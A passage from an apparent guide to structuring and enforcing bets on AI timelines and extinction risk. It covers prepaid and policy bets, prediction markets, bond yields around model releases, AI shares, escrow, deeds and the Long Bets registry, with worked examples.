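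Another commenter objected that Manheim had accepted odds he considered nearly fair. The commenter wanted people to make bets they expected to be very profitable, because odds that one side finds barely acceptable reveal less about where the two disagree. Manheim said he mainly wanted his pessimism on the record. He also called the bet a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. If the money would do 1.5 times as much good in that case, his break-even probability falls from 33% to 25%. But the money goes to an organization he chooses and can't replace his own income, so the hedge works only if that organization needs money more in a slump.

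A sign that tracks AI more closely usually appears later. Kwa thought there was more than a 25% chance that world energy consumption would grow by over 25% in some year before 2035. It is hard to imagine an ordinary boom causing that, so f is close to zero. Grilo suggested staking $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, so Kwa would break even at a probability of 25%. But under Grilo's draft, no one would pay until July 2035, even if consumption jumped in 2029. Kwa declined, partly because he thought financial markets would offer better odds on something so unlikely. A pessimist would do better with terms that required payment within a month of the first figure showing such growth.

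### Policies that make survival more likely

Most survival-dependent bets pay the pessimist in the world where money is worth least. A 2026 proposal reverses this by having the pessimist bet that governments will adopt a policy that makes a catastrophe less likely or at least delays it, such as a moratorium on new data centers, a federal AI safety law or a serious agreement between the United States and China. The pessimist wins money if the policy passes, and probably has longer to use it, but loses money if the policy fails and the world may not last.

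Suppose Ruth stakes $100 against Paul's $900 that Congress will pass a moratorium by the end of 2029. They both think the chance is 8%. In cash terms the bet is bad for Ruth, who expects to lose $20, and good for Paul, who expects to gain $20. But Ruth thinks a dollar will do 90% as much for her as it does today if the moratorium passes, and only 40% as much if it fails. Her expected gain, in dollars of today's usefulness, is

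0.08 × $900 × 0.9 − 0.92 × $100 × 0.4 = $28.

Her break-even probability is 4.7% instead of 10%. She and Paul both want the bet, even though they agree on how likely Congress is to pass the moratorium, because they disagree about how useful money will be if it fails. Paul could be anyone who doubts that the moratorium will pass and expects to need money whether or not it does; he doesn't have to be an AI enthusiast.

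This makes the bet easy to arrange but very weak evidence of what anyone thinks about AI. Someone who sees only that Ruth backed the moratorium might conclude she expects it to pass.

Ruth also has to be careful with the 40%. If she would spend the $100 within weeks of the deadline and doesn't expect a catastrophe until years later, the money would buy her as much without a moratorium as with one. The advantage exists only if she might never have had time to use the money she loses.

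It can even reverse for someone who wants to spend the money on preventing a catastrophe. A donor might have little left to do after a strong policy passes, and nothing after a complete political defeat. Money might be most useful after a narrow failure, when a little more campaigning could succeed. Such a donor should perhaps bet against the policy, but a simple bet on whether it passes pays the same after a narrow failure as after a crushing one.

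A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a bet also changes people's incentives. Ruth has an extra reason to campaign for the moratorium, but Paul now has a reason to oppose it, since he gains $100 if it fails and loses $900 if it passes. Neither is likely to lobby over stakes this small. With millions at stake, the bet could fund opposition to the moratorium, and Ruth meanwhile couldn't spend her stake on campaigning for it.

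### Selling when opinion moves

A trader on a prediction market can sell shares long before the market settles. Suppose Ruth buys 1,000 shares at 10 cents each, for a total of $100. Each share pays $1 if an AI system runs a large company without human managers by the end of 2032. Ruth thinks money will lose its use soon after such a system appears, so the payout would be worth nothing to her. A year later, an impressive demonstration raises the price to 30 cents, and she sells her shares for $300, making a $200 profit even though the event has not happened.

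Let s be the chance that the price reaches 30 cents while she can still use the money. If the shares are otherwise worthless to her, her expected gain per share in cents is

30s − 10,

so she breaks even when s is one in three. Her probability of the event itself does not appear in the formula. If Ruth is 90% sure that AI will run a company by 2032, but sees only a 20% chance that other traders will come round in time, she expects to lose 4 cents a share. Paul might think the event impossible but see a 50% chance of a wave of excitement. He expects to gain 5 cents a share by buying exactly the same thing.

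Ruth can improve her position by setting a date to sell even if opinion has not moved. If she could still get 5 cents then, she would break even with s at 20%.

Ruth also needs some reason to think that opinion will shift more than the current price allows for. Ignoring interest, if 10 cents is a fair price, the chance that it ever reaches 30 is at most one in three. Otherwise anyone could profit on average by buying at 10 and planning to sell at 30. Ruth must therefore expect evidence that will surprise the people who set today's price, and knowing that AI is advancing quickly isn't enough.

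This strategy does not work well with shares in extinction itself. The final holder gets nothing if humanity survives and can't collect if it dies out, so the only reason to pay 30 cents for a share is the hope of selling it to someone else. A trader who thinks this through won't want to be the last buyer. Ruth needs to bet on a milestone that leaves people alive to collect a dollar and care about it, even if she doubts they will have long to spend it.

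The newsletter Strange Loop Canon argues that pessimists who refuse every trade of this kind must believe both that they are right and that they won't convince anyone else before it is too late. A pessimist who expects warning signs could buy put options, which gain value if share prices crash, and replace them as they expire. One who starts too early may still run out of money before opinion moves. The newsletter concedes that there is no market bet for someone who expects the catastrophe to come without warning.

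### Betting on interest rates

Bonds offer a much larger market in which to wait for others to change their minds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), argue that investors who expected AI to transform the world soon would push up real interest rates, whether they expected a boom or extinction. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information. Their starting point is a standard formula for the real interest rate,

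r = ρ + σg.

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, and σ is how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over time. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract money. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the rate, by about 5 percentage points.

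At the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model to see what the rate would be if investors took transformative AI seriously. They gave it a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, with the annual chance later rising to 4%. They assumed it would cause extinction in 15% of cases and growth of 30% a year in the rest. The 30-year rate in the model rose from 2.8% without AI to 5.9%. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2027, the rate rose by 13 percentage points. Real rates had never gone above 5% in their data, so they concluded that either such short timelines were wrong or investors were making an enormous mistake.

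Someone who thinks investors are mistaken can sell bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them now and buying them back later. This makes money if interest rates rise, because existing bonds then lose value. For a small rise in yield, the annual return a buyer earns, a bond's price falls by roughly that rise multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how long the holder waits for payment. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose 60% if rates rose by 3 percentage points. The formula overstates the loss for a rise this large. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its yield went from 1.6% to 4.6%, which would still give the short seller a large profit.

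The seller gets this profit only if rates rise in time. Chow and colleagues admit that investors might never correct their mistake if AI killed everyone overnight, but they say only pessimists who expect such a sudden takeover can use that as an excuse. Critics replied that even a slower transformation gives investors little reason to make the trade, because it ties up their capital until shortly before they die or become too rich to care. The critics argued that investors would do better to spend more now, but that no individual can spend enough to move the world's interest rates. If the critics are right, low rates could persist even though some well-informed investors expect AI soon.

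A bet on interest rates also can't distinguish hope about AI from fear of it. When Chow and colleagues raised the share of cases ending in extinction from zero to 100%, the 30-year rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Ruth could make this trade because she expects to die, and someone else could make it because they expect to become rich.

The evidence for the extinction half of the argument is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people were responding to their own prospects, and someone who fears for all humanity may behave differently. One critic compared the position to a losing hand at cards, which a good player plays as if the few cards that could still save the game will turn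 up. By this reasoning, a pessimist would keep saving for the futures in which people survive.

### What happens to bonds when a new model appears

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, whereas they should rise if good news about AI raises interest rates. The July 2026 version of their study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and they stayed lower for about six weeks.

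Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many kinds of bond at once, they found that the chance of a result this extreme was about 4% using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% using 30 days, which include more unrelated news. A different test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15% for the same windows.

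They then sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI changed. The expected date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17. A pessimist who had sold a 20-year bond short would have lost about 2% whenever its yield fell by a tenth of a percentage point, just as forecasters were moving toward the pessimist's view.

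A simple economic model implies that the average release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. It would be odd for investors to become that much gloomier about growth, or that much less worried about extinction, because AI was getting better. Andrews and Farboodi treat these estimates as a reason to look for other explanations.

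One of their tests bears on whether winnings will be worth anything. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds are both useless to an investor who is dead or who can have everything free. If only the chance of ending up in such a world had changed, the prices of the two bonds would have moved in the same proportion, and their ratio would have stayed the same. But the ratio changed for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, so at least part of the price movement must come from what investors expect in worlds where money still matters.

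Falling yields and rising hopes for growth could have several explanations. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Marginal Revolution objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. It might bring new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones, and people might save to afford them. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* argues that if AI enriches shareholders while threatening bondholders' wages, the bondholders may save more even as the economy booms. In that model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds grows from 6% to over 20%.

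Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth brings in much more tax but raises spending only slightly. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and that nominal yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for it. The observed fall was far smaller, so even a small improvement in growth prospects could explain it. But the price of insurance against a US default did not change consistently around the releases. If investors had come to see the debt as safer, that price should have fallen.

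The choice of releases matters too. Nearly all the models in the original sample were closed, so their developers keep the underlying files private. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed models and 23 open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Together, the releases had roughly no effect. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with the later result from Andrews and Farboodi. The difference between open and closed releases may come from beliefs about who will profit from AI, or from something else that moved bonds around the same dates.

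In March 2026, interest rates were still lower than the technology industry's hopes for AI implied. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that month, discusses why. For now, selling bonds short is a poor way to bet on AI. Someone can be right that progress will be fast and still lose money, because it is unclear which way bond prices should move.

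### Holding AI shares

Buying shares in AI companies and their suppliers is the obvious alternative. Some people worried about AI bought shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and became rich. A buyer doesn't have to find someone willing to bet against them, and the shares have no expiry date. The owner can sell while money is still useful and can't lose more than the purchase price. Shares may also pay best when the owner's job is at risk, in which case the collection factor is above 1.

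An Nvidia share is a bet that AI will be valuable, not that it will be dangerous. Strange Loop Canon makes this objection to people who cite their Nvidia profits as proof that they acted on their fears. An optimist would have bought the same shares. If Ruth and Paul agree that AI will be enormously profitable but disagree about whether it will kill people, they can't use the shares to bet on their disagreement.

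Share prices can also fall when AI succeeds. A common way to value a share is to divide next year's dividend by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. A share paying $5, with a required return of 7% and growth of 2%, is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02), or $100. If growth rises to 4% and nothing else changes, the share is worth about $167. But if faster growth also raises interest rates and investors require 11%, the share is worth 5/(0.11 − 0.04), or about $71, even though the company is doing better. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a sign of investors' expectations partly because rates affect the price of every asset.

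Share prices may already reflect the gains investors expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Somebody who buys shares now needs AI to do better than the firms are planning for. In the study of model releases, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved clearly, whether or not the release led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Traders may have expected the releases, or the effects may have been too small to separate from other monthly share price movements.

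Buying a diversified set of AI shares is still reasonable for someone who expects faster progress than other investors do and plans to sell before things go wrong. The purchase is weak evidence of whether that person expects disaster.

### Buying attention and work

Kokotajlo bought Google shares because the company owns the AI laboratory DeepMind, but they could only bring him more money, and he wanted knowledge and help. Writing as kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, he proposed three trades with people who expected AI to take longer:

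1. He pays them now. If they later come to agree with him to a significant degree, they admit publicly that he was right and give him a platform.
2. He pays for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with the right to another two hours whenever he chooses.
3. They spend a fixed share of their working hours on his projects for five years. For the rest of his life, he spends the same share of his on theirs.

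Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to take longer, said which of these he would accept. He would take money for the public admission, but thought he would make it anyway. Kokotajlo conceded that the trade was useful only with people who would give credit if they had promised to and not otherwise, perhaps a small group. It also rewards the other person for not admitting a change of mind. Tying the promise to an event would help:

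> If [milestone] happens by [date], Paul will publish a statement within one month that Ruth predicted it and he did not, and will give her one hour to speak at his next public event.

This makes the admission less meaningful, since Paul can publish the statement without believing Ruth's reasons were good. But it gives Ruth a hearing when she may badly need one.

Shah said he would sell an hour of conversation for $1,000 even if it had no other benefit, so four hours would cost at most $4,000, though perhaps twice that while he was busy. He added that he would probably talk for free if Kokotajlo couldn't understand his position otherwise. Kokotajlo replied that he might pay the $4,000, especially if he could count it as part of his donations for the year. Shah doubted that either of them would change much, because in his experience people with very different beliefs seldom act differently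 after a discussion. Of the three trades, this one deals most directly with the disagreement, and Kokotajlo would get the conversations he paid for within weeks, though no one could guarantee that they would change anyone's mind.

The exchange of work resembles a prepaid bet with hours instead of dollars. Suppose each side gives 200 hours a year. Kokotajlo receives 1,000 hours in the first five years and gives back 6,000 if he then works for another 30 years. Counting every hour equally, he breaks even only if there is an 83% chance (1 − 1/6) that he never has to give any back. He estimates a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030, so to break even he would need to value an early hour at three times a later one.

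Shah objected that the hours would lose most of their value, because he guessed that he would have between a tenth and a hundredth of his usual impact on a project he didn't believe in. At a tenth, Kokotajlo's 1,000 hours would achieve as much as 100 normal ones, and the hours he gave back later might be no better. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism. The trade makes sense only for people who already respect each other's projects, and they may not need a bet to start working together.

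### A ticket to a refuge

Hanson has proposed tradable tickets to disaster refuges. A ticket gives its holder a place in a shelter, so it is worth most in a disaster, when a cash prize may be worth nothing. The holder can also sell it beforehand if other people become more worried.

Suppose a place would be worth $200,000 to Ruth in a disaster. She sees a 2% chance of one in 2030 and a 50% chance that the refuge would work and let her in. A ticket valid for that year is worth

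0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000

to her. If buyers like her later put the chance of disaster at 6%, she could sell for around $6,000. The price on its own doesn't say how likely they think a disaster is, since a 1% chance and a perfectly reliable refuge would also give $2,000. Comparing two tickets is more informative. If a ticket to the same refuge for 2031 costs $3,000, buyers think a disaster is half as likely again in that year, provided they expect the refuge to work equally well and value a place the same.

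A refuge may protect people from a collapse of trade or an engineered epidemic, but not from an AI that searches for survivors. The guards would also have to honor the tickets when no court could force them to. For the AI disasters that worry Yudkowsky, buying a ticket to use it makes little sense, and buying one to resell is another bet on opinion.

### Choosing among the five

The bettor should write down the date after which money would be of no use to them, then bet on the first event they expect before that date and the other side doubts. Payment must also be due before that date. If Ruth expects job losses in 2028 and a catastrophe in 2032, she should bet on employment. If she expects no visible damage before the catastrophe but thinks governments will act, she can bet on a policy, at odds that account for how useful the money would be to her whether or not the policy is adopted. If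 she thinks a demonstration will change people's minds, a tradable share suits her better, as long as she also decides when to sell.

AI shares suit someone who disagrees with the market about profits, and bonds suit someone who can explain why yields will rise even though they have recently tended to fall on good AI news. If two choices look equally profitable, the one with the larger h − f is the better test of who is right about AI.

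Ruth may expect nothing unusual to happen before the catastrophe and no one to change their mind. In that case, a bet on an earlier event won't help her. She can still make a prepaid bet, or pay Paul for two hours of his time and try to persuade him.

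## Making sure the loser pays

In a prepaid bet Paul has to wait years for Ruth's money, and in an ordinary bet either party could end up waiting for the other to pay. Over ten years the loser may go bankrupt, die, lose touch or regret the promise. The parties can guard against most of this, but every safeguard takes money or effort, and a $500 bet doesn't justify $1,000 in legal fees.

### A promise and a reputation

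Most bets on AI depend on the loser keeping their word. Jeff Kaufman, who has made several long bets, writes in *Long Term Bets* that he usually just agrees to the terms and confirms them by email. When there is more money or less trust, he suggests a joint investment account that goes to the winner. When trust is very low, he recommends the Long Bets registry.

A promise ties up no money, and it protects the winner as long as defaulting would hurt the loser more than paying. Colbourn would have liked to rely on his reputation, but he accepted that strangers wouldn't take his word. Before his bet with Grilo, he had spent nearly a year offering prepaid bets on X and had found one taker, for about $30.

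Reputation doesn't help if the loser has no money. The 2026 growth bet has no escrow, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, so Albanie and Cohen both rely on Ho to pay $200,000 if they win.

A creditor should also ask what else the other person has promised to pay. Colbourn will owe Grilo at least €20,000 in January 2028, and another donor more than $4,000 in the same month. These debts should be manageable, since he told Grilo in 2024 that he would probably be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027, barring upheaval from AI. But he also said that he rarely holds much cash, and Grilo's terms don't stop him from making more bets of the same kind.

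### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the stakes until settlement, so the loser can't spend the money or refuse to hand it over. The main expense is the lock-up cost, which the bettors can reduce by depositing an asset that grows. Warren Buffett did this when he bet the investment firm Protégé Partners that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. According to Buffett's account, quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, each side paid $318,250 for US Treasury bonds that would pay $500,000 at the end of the bet and nothing before then. Similarly, Paul could secure the $400 he might owe Ruth in four years with a bond costing about $342, if it yields 4%.

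With five years left, Buffett's bonds had risen to 95.7% of their final value. Holding them would have earned less than 0.9% a year from then on, so the two sides agreed to sell them and buy shares in Buffett's company. Terms for a long escrow should specify whether the parties can change the investment and who bears the loss if the new one falls.

The deposit can be smaller than the debt if the loser cares about his reputation for paying. Suppose Paul will owe Ruth $400 if he loses, and would give up $300 rather than become known as someone who doesn't pay his bets. If he deposits a little over $100, and Ruth receives it automatically when she wins, he will owe her less than $300 more and should prefer to pay. He then ties up only about a quarter of the money that a full deposit would require.

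Escrow fails if the holder steals the money, goes out of business or can't tell who won. The terms therefore need to name a successor to the holder and a judge whose ruling the holder must follow. Escrow suits prepaid bets less well than ordinary ones, because the pessimist in a prepaid bet needs the cash before the bet is settled.

### When a court will enforce a bet

In Great Britain a private bet can be an enforceable contract. Under section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005, in force since September 2007, a contract's connection with gambling does not prevent a court from enforcing it. The Act also lets individuals bet with each other without a license, unless they do so as a business. Section 335 doesn't apply to bets made before it took effect, so the two members of St Peter's College who bet £10 in 1986 must still rely on each other's honor in 2036.

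The usual rules of contract still apply. The parties must have intended to be legally bound, and a court may doubt that they did if they made the bet over drinks or called it an honor commitment. Bettors who want to be able to sue should write that the agreement is legally binding and name the country whose law governs it.

Whether a US court will enforce a private bet depends mainly on state law, and often it won't. New York's General Obligations Law is especially broad. It makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful and the resulting contracts void, which seems to cover a bet on AI. It also lets someone who has put up a stake sue the winner or the stakeholder to get it back, even after losing, so escrow offers less protection in New York than it appears to. Some other states don't prosecute small bets between friends, but their courts may still refuse to enforce the debt.

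### Pledging a house

Property can secure a debt without locking up cash, and the owner of a house can still live in it or rent it out. One reader of Grilo's announcement was willing to bet $1,000 to $10,000 against Colbourn's side if the debt was secured by a building or another asset that is hard to sell quickly. Colbourn was willing to pledge a house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable.

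Another commenter proposed writing the deal as a promissory note, a written promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date, secured by a mortgage on the house. The note would not need to mention extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A fixed promise like this doesn't work for an ordinary bet on an AI milestone, because the debt has to depend on who won.

The commenter warned that if the deal is called a loan, a court might find its interest rate usurious, meaning illegally high. New York, for example, caps interest on most loans to individuals below $250,000 at 16% a year and voids loans with higher rates, so the lender can lose the original sum as well. Grilo's bet has an implied real rate of about 21%. An extinction clause might exempt the deal from the cap, since usury law generally applies only when the borrower must repay whatever happens. But the clause would also make the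 deal look like a wager again.

Colbourn's house is in England, which has no general cap on interest, though a court can change the terms of an unfair loan. The lender would still have to follow the formalities for a mortgage, including registering it so that later lenders can see the existing claim on the house. In many places it is also hard to force the sale of a home the borrower lives in. This would have been less of a problem with Colbourn, who rents the house to short-term visitors.

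A mortgage protects the optimist only as far as the house's value exceeds any earlier debts on it. Suppose Ruth's house is worth $300,000, she owes a bank $250,000, and she pledges the house to Paul as well. If its price falls by 20%, a forced sale raises $240,000 and the bank takes all of it. Even when the house is worth enough to cover both debts, legal and valuation fees could use up much of the expected profit on a €10,000 bet.

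### Locking up cryptocurrency

Colbourn holds much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which its owner can lock in a smart contract, a program that releases the money when certain conditions hold. No court or escrow agent has to act. The difficulty is that the price can fall a long way before the debt is due, so the borrower has to lock up far more than the debt. To cover a debt of D after the price falls by a fraction f, the collateral must start at

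D/(1 − f).

A $20,000 debt needs $40,000 of collateral to stay fully covered if the collateral loses 50% of its value, and $100,000 if it loses 80%. Colbourn thought tying up that much would make him miss too many other opportunities. The collateral would still gain value if the market rose, but he couldn't sell it or use it for anything else.

The code may contain a mistake that lets someone take the money or traps it forever. An ordinary bet also needs somebody to tell the program who won, and that person could lie or make an error. With a prepaid bet on extinction, the program can release the money on the agreed date without checking anything, because if humanity is extinct it doesn't matter who receives it.

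### A gift deed with two installments

In March 2025 a donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn had chosen. In return, Colbourn promised to give the donor, or a charity of the donor's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both sums are in 2025 dollars, and each is due only if more than one billion biological humans are alive at the time. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) includes these terms and a template for others to use.

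Under the population condition, Colbourn would owe nothing after some catastrophes that people survive, such as one that killed nearly nine in ten and left 900 million alive. Under his terms with Grilo, he or his heirs would still have to pay if they were among the survivors.

#### Why a deed

The donor says doubts about legal enforcement seemed to be holding back similar arrangements. A promise to make a gift isn't normally binding, because the recipient gives nothing in return. English law and legal systems derived from it make an exception for a deed, a formal document that the giver usually signs in front of a witness. The two sides can therefore write their exchange as a donation now and a binding promise of conditional gifts later, without mentioning a bet.

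A court that refuses to enforce wagers might still decide that the two gifts were a single wager, despite the wording. Most American states no longer give a deed this special force, although some courts enforce promises to charities on other grounds. As bruce says, the deed was the most accessible option, not the most enforceable. In England, where a court can enforce a bet anyway, a deed makes the intention to be legally bound clear and gives the creditor twelve years to sue instead of six.

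#### What the installments change

In this bet, Colbourn repays one and a half times the donation, compared with twice the donation in his bet with Grilo, but he repays it sooner. If each payment comes mid-month, the implied real interest rate is about 20.6% a year, almost the same as in his bets with Grilo and Caplan.

Splitting the repayment raises the chance of catastrophe at which a pessimist breaks even. Ignoring interest, Colbourn would break even on a single payment of $7,500 in January 2028 if the chance of a catastrophe by then were 33%. With two installments, the chance has to be about 41% if the yearly risk is constant. If he thinks all the danger comes after July 2026, he has to count on paying the first installment, so the chance has to be 57%.

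The donor also has less to lose from a default. Once the first $3,125 arrives, only $1,875 of the original $5,000 is still outstanding, and the donor has seen Colbourn pay once. If he misses the first payment, the donor finds out 18 months earlier than with a single debt due in 2028. The parties can make the warning more useful with an extra clause:

> If the first payment was due under the population condition and is more than 60 days late, the second payment becomes due immediately.

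There seems to be no public report of whether Colbourn made the July 2026 payment. Such a report would be useful evidence of whether he pays what he owes, because the payment was due well before his larger debt to Grilo.

Installments can secure ordinary bets too. Suppose Ruth and Paul agree to settle up as a public forecast of the kitchen robot changes. The forecast starts at 20% and reaches 50% after a year. Ruth's claim on the $500 pot is then worth $250 instead of $100, so Paul pays her $150. If the robot arrives, he owes her another $250, and if it doesn't, she owes him $250. Neither has to trust the other for the full $400. But both must have cash ready when the forecast moves, and they need a forecast that neither can manipulate.

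### Heirs and charities

Several prepaid bets require the pessimist's heirs to pay. The law already partly protects the creditor, since a dead person's debts generally come out of the estate before heirs receive anything. But heirs don't normally have to pay those debts with their own money, and a bet they didn't sign can't require them to.

Paul could also lose his claim by waiting. Suppose Ruth dies in the third year of a ten-year bet. Many American states follow some version of the Uniform Probate Code, which bars most claims not presented within a year of death. In England, executors who advertise for claims can distribute the estate after two months without being personally liable for debts they didn't know about. Paul has to learn of Ruth's death and claim a debt that isn't due yet and may never be. Ruth can help by mentioning the bet in her will and telling her executor how to reach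 him. A life insurance policy payable to Paul would also cover her death, and its cost would be modest if she is young and healthy.

Naming a charity as the payee solves the problem of the winner dying before collecting. If Ruth wants her winnings to pay for malaria nets, the nets do the same good whether or not she is alive, so her collection factor depends only on the chance that the loser pays and that the charity can still use the money. Naming a charity therefore helps with a 30-year bet on robots but not with a bet on extinction.

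The loser may also find it easier to give to a good cause than to an opponent. Colbourn thought direct donations helped the parties trust each other, and Grilo found the bet easier to justify to his family because the money was going to an organization. Tax can complicate payment when the two sides live in different countries. PauseAI has a Dutch legal entity, so Grilo looked for a Dutch donor who could donate in his place and pay less income tax, but couldn't find one.

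The terms should say who chooses the charity. In the growth bet, if MacAskill wins, Moll "will direct $40,000 to a charity he chooses" that works on AI safety or similar risks. "He" could mean either man. The terms should also give the charity the right to claim the money directly, in case the winner has died and the loser refuses to pay.

### Long Bets

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002, as Kelly recounts in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it and pays all winnings to charity. Some of its predictions extend far beyond a human lifetime, including one described by Business Insider that won't come due for nearly 1,000 years.

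Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a predictor pays $50 to publish a prediction with an argument. The prediction must be about something socially or scientifically important, at least two years ahead. If someone challenges it and the predictor accepts, each side puts up at least $200, always at even odds. The foundation receives the stakes immediately, as tax-deductible donations, and invests them. It keeps half of the growth and gives the stakes and the other half to the winning charity.

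If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, the bet is over. Otherwise the foundation decides. A living winner can name a different charity at the end. If the winner is dead and the original charity has disappeared or changed radically, the foundation picks the closest alternative. The loser can't default, because both bettors handed over the money at the start. But since the stakes are legally donations, the foundation can't guarantee that the chosen charity will receive them, and relies instead on the fact that a broken promise would be public.

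The donation structure lets Long Bets operate in what the rules call "a nation that outlaws private gambling". Long Bets also chooses to require even odds, which rules out bets on many disagreements. Ruth and Paul both put the kitchen robot's chances below 50%, so neither would back it at even money unless they chose a later date. Branwen knew of no legal reason for the even-odds rule and recommended dropping it.

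Branwen's other main objection was the return on the money. A donor could instead invest in shares and give the proceeds to the same charity later. If shares return 7% a year, a bettor needs at least these chances of winning for Long Bets to deliver more money to the charity:

| Years to settlement | Fund adds 3.5% a year to the stakes | Fund adds 3% | Fund adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 54% | 57% |
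| 5 | 59% | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 70% | 73% | 98% |
| 15 | 82% | 89% | Impossible |

The 3% column uses Branwen's optimistic guess for the fund in 2017, and the last column uses his worst case. The 3.5% column shows the cost of the foundation's share alone, if the fund also earned 7% and the foundation took half of that return each year. At 3%, a bet longer than about 18 years gives the winner's charity less than the winner's own stake would have grown to in shares, even if the bettor is certain to win. Kurzweil and Kapor's 27-year bet on the Turing test would give the charity only about 72% of that amount. Kaufman made a similar comparison in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), using a charitable account that lets donors give now and choose the recipients later.

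One of the programmers who built Long Bets replied in a discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that this misses why people make these bets. Buffett wanted a clear public test of two opposing views and didn't need a better way to give to charity. The bet was in the news for more than ten years. Few other bettors can expect that much publicity, and even Buffett didn't let the foundation hold his money.

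The registry also had only 20 open bets when Branwen reviewed it in February 2017, with total stakes of about $42,000 apart from Buffett's. At a 3% return, the foundation's half of the growth would have been around $630 a year, far too little to run the service. A bettor with a 20-year horizon therefore relies on the foundation's other income and its willingness to keep running the service. Branwen found the foundation's finances healthy and knew of no complaints about the nine bets it had settled.

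### Using an exchange

On a prediction exchange such as Kalshi, both sides pay before they trade, so the winner doesn't need to know or trust the loser. The operator holds the money and decides the result under published rules. Exchanges also have a legal advantage in the United States, where a private bet on an economic statistic might count as a swap under the federal Commodity Exchange Act. People without large investments can trade swaps only on a registered exchange.

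The winner then depends on the operator. Intrade, a prediction market based in Ireland, handled $230 million on the 2012 US presidential election alone, by Branwen's count. It stopped trading in March 2013 after finding possible financial irregularities.

An operator's failure can hurt a bettor more than a loser's default. Suppose Ruth buys the robot at 20 cents on the dollar on an exchange that has a 3% chance each year of failing and losing its customers' money, and so a 74% chance of lasting ten years. If it fails, Ruth loses her $100 deposit whether or not she was right, so her break-even probability rises from 20% to about 27%. In a handshake bet with a 26% chance that Paul defaults, her break-even probability would be about 25%, because she pays nothing unless she loses. An exchange that keeps customers' money in a separate account reduces this risk. A trader can also sell early if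 the operator begins to look unsafe, but may get a lower price if other traders have noticed too.

Exchanges choose which contracts to list, and they seldom list any for dates ten years away. Ruth and Paul would probably have to accept a milestone close to theirs but not the same.

### Matching the method to the bet

These suggestions are for people who know each other only slightly. Old friends, or people who are well known and wealthy, can often use the method one row higher.

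| Stake on the larger side | Under 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Terms confirmed by email | Email, with a yearly reminder and a charity as substitute payee | Long Bets if even odds suit both; otherwise a promise with charities as payees |
| $1,000 to $25,000 | An exchange if it lists the milestone; otherwise a partial deposit | A deposit that earns a return; for a prepaid bet, a deed with installments | Long Bets, or a joint investment account with charities as payees |
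| Over $25,000 | Professional escrow, after legal advice | Escrow in bonds that mature at settlement; for a prepaid bet, a mortgage | Bonds or shares held by a trust, with a successor trustee and charities as payees |

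## Settling, conceding early and learning from the result

At settlement, the parties compare the evidence with the written criteria, take any disagreement to the judge they named, and pay. They can then publish what they learned, which may be worth more than the money in a $100 bet.

### Claiming victory too soon

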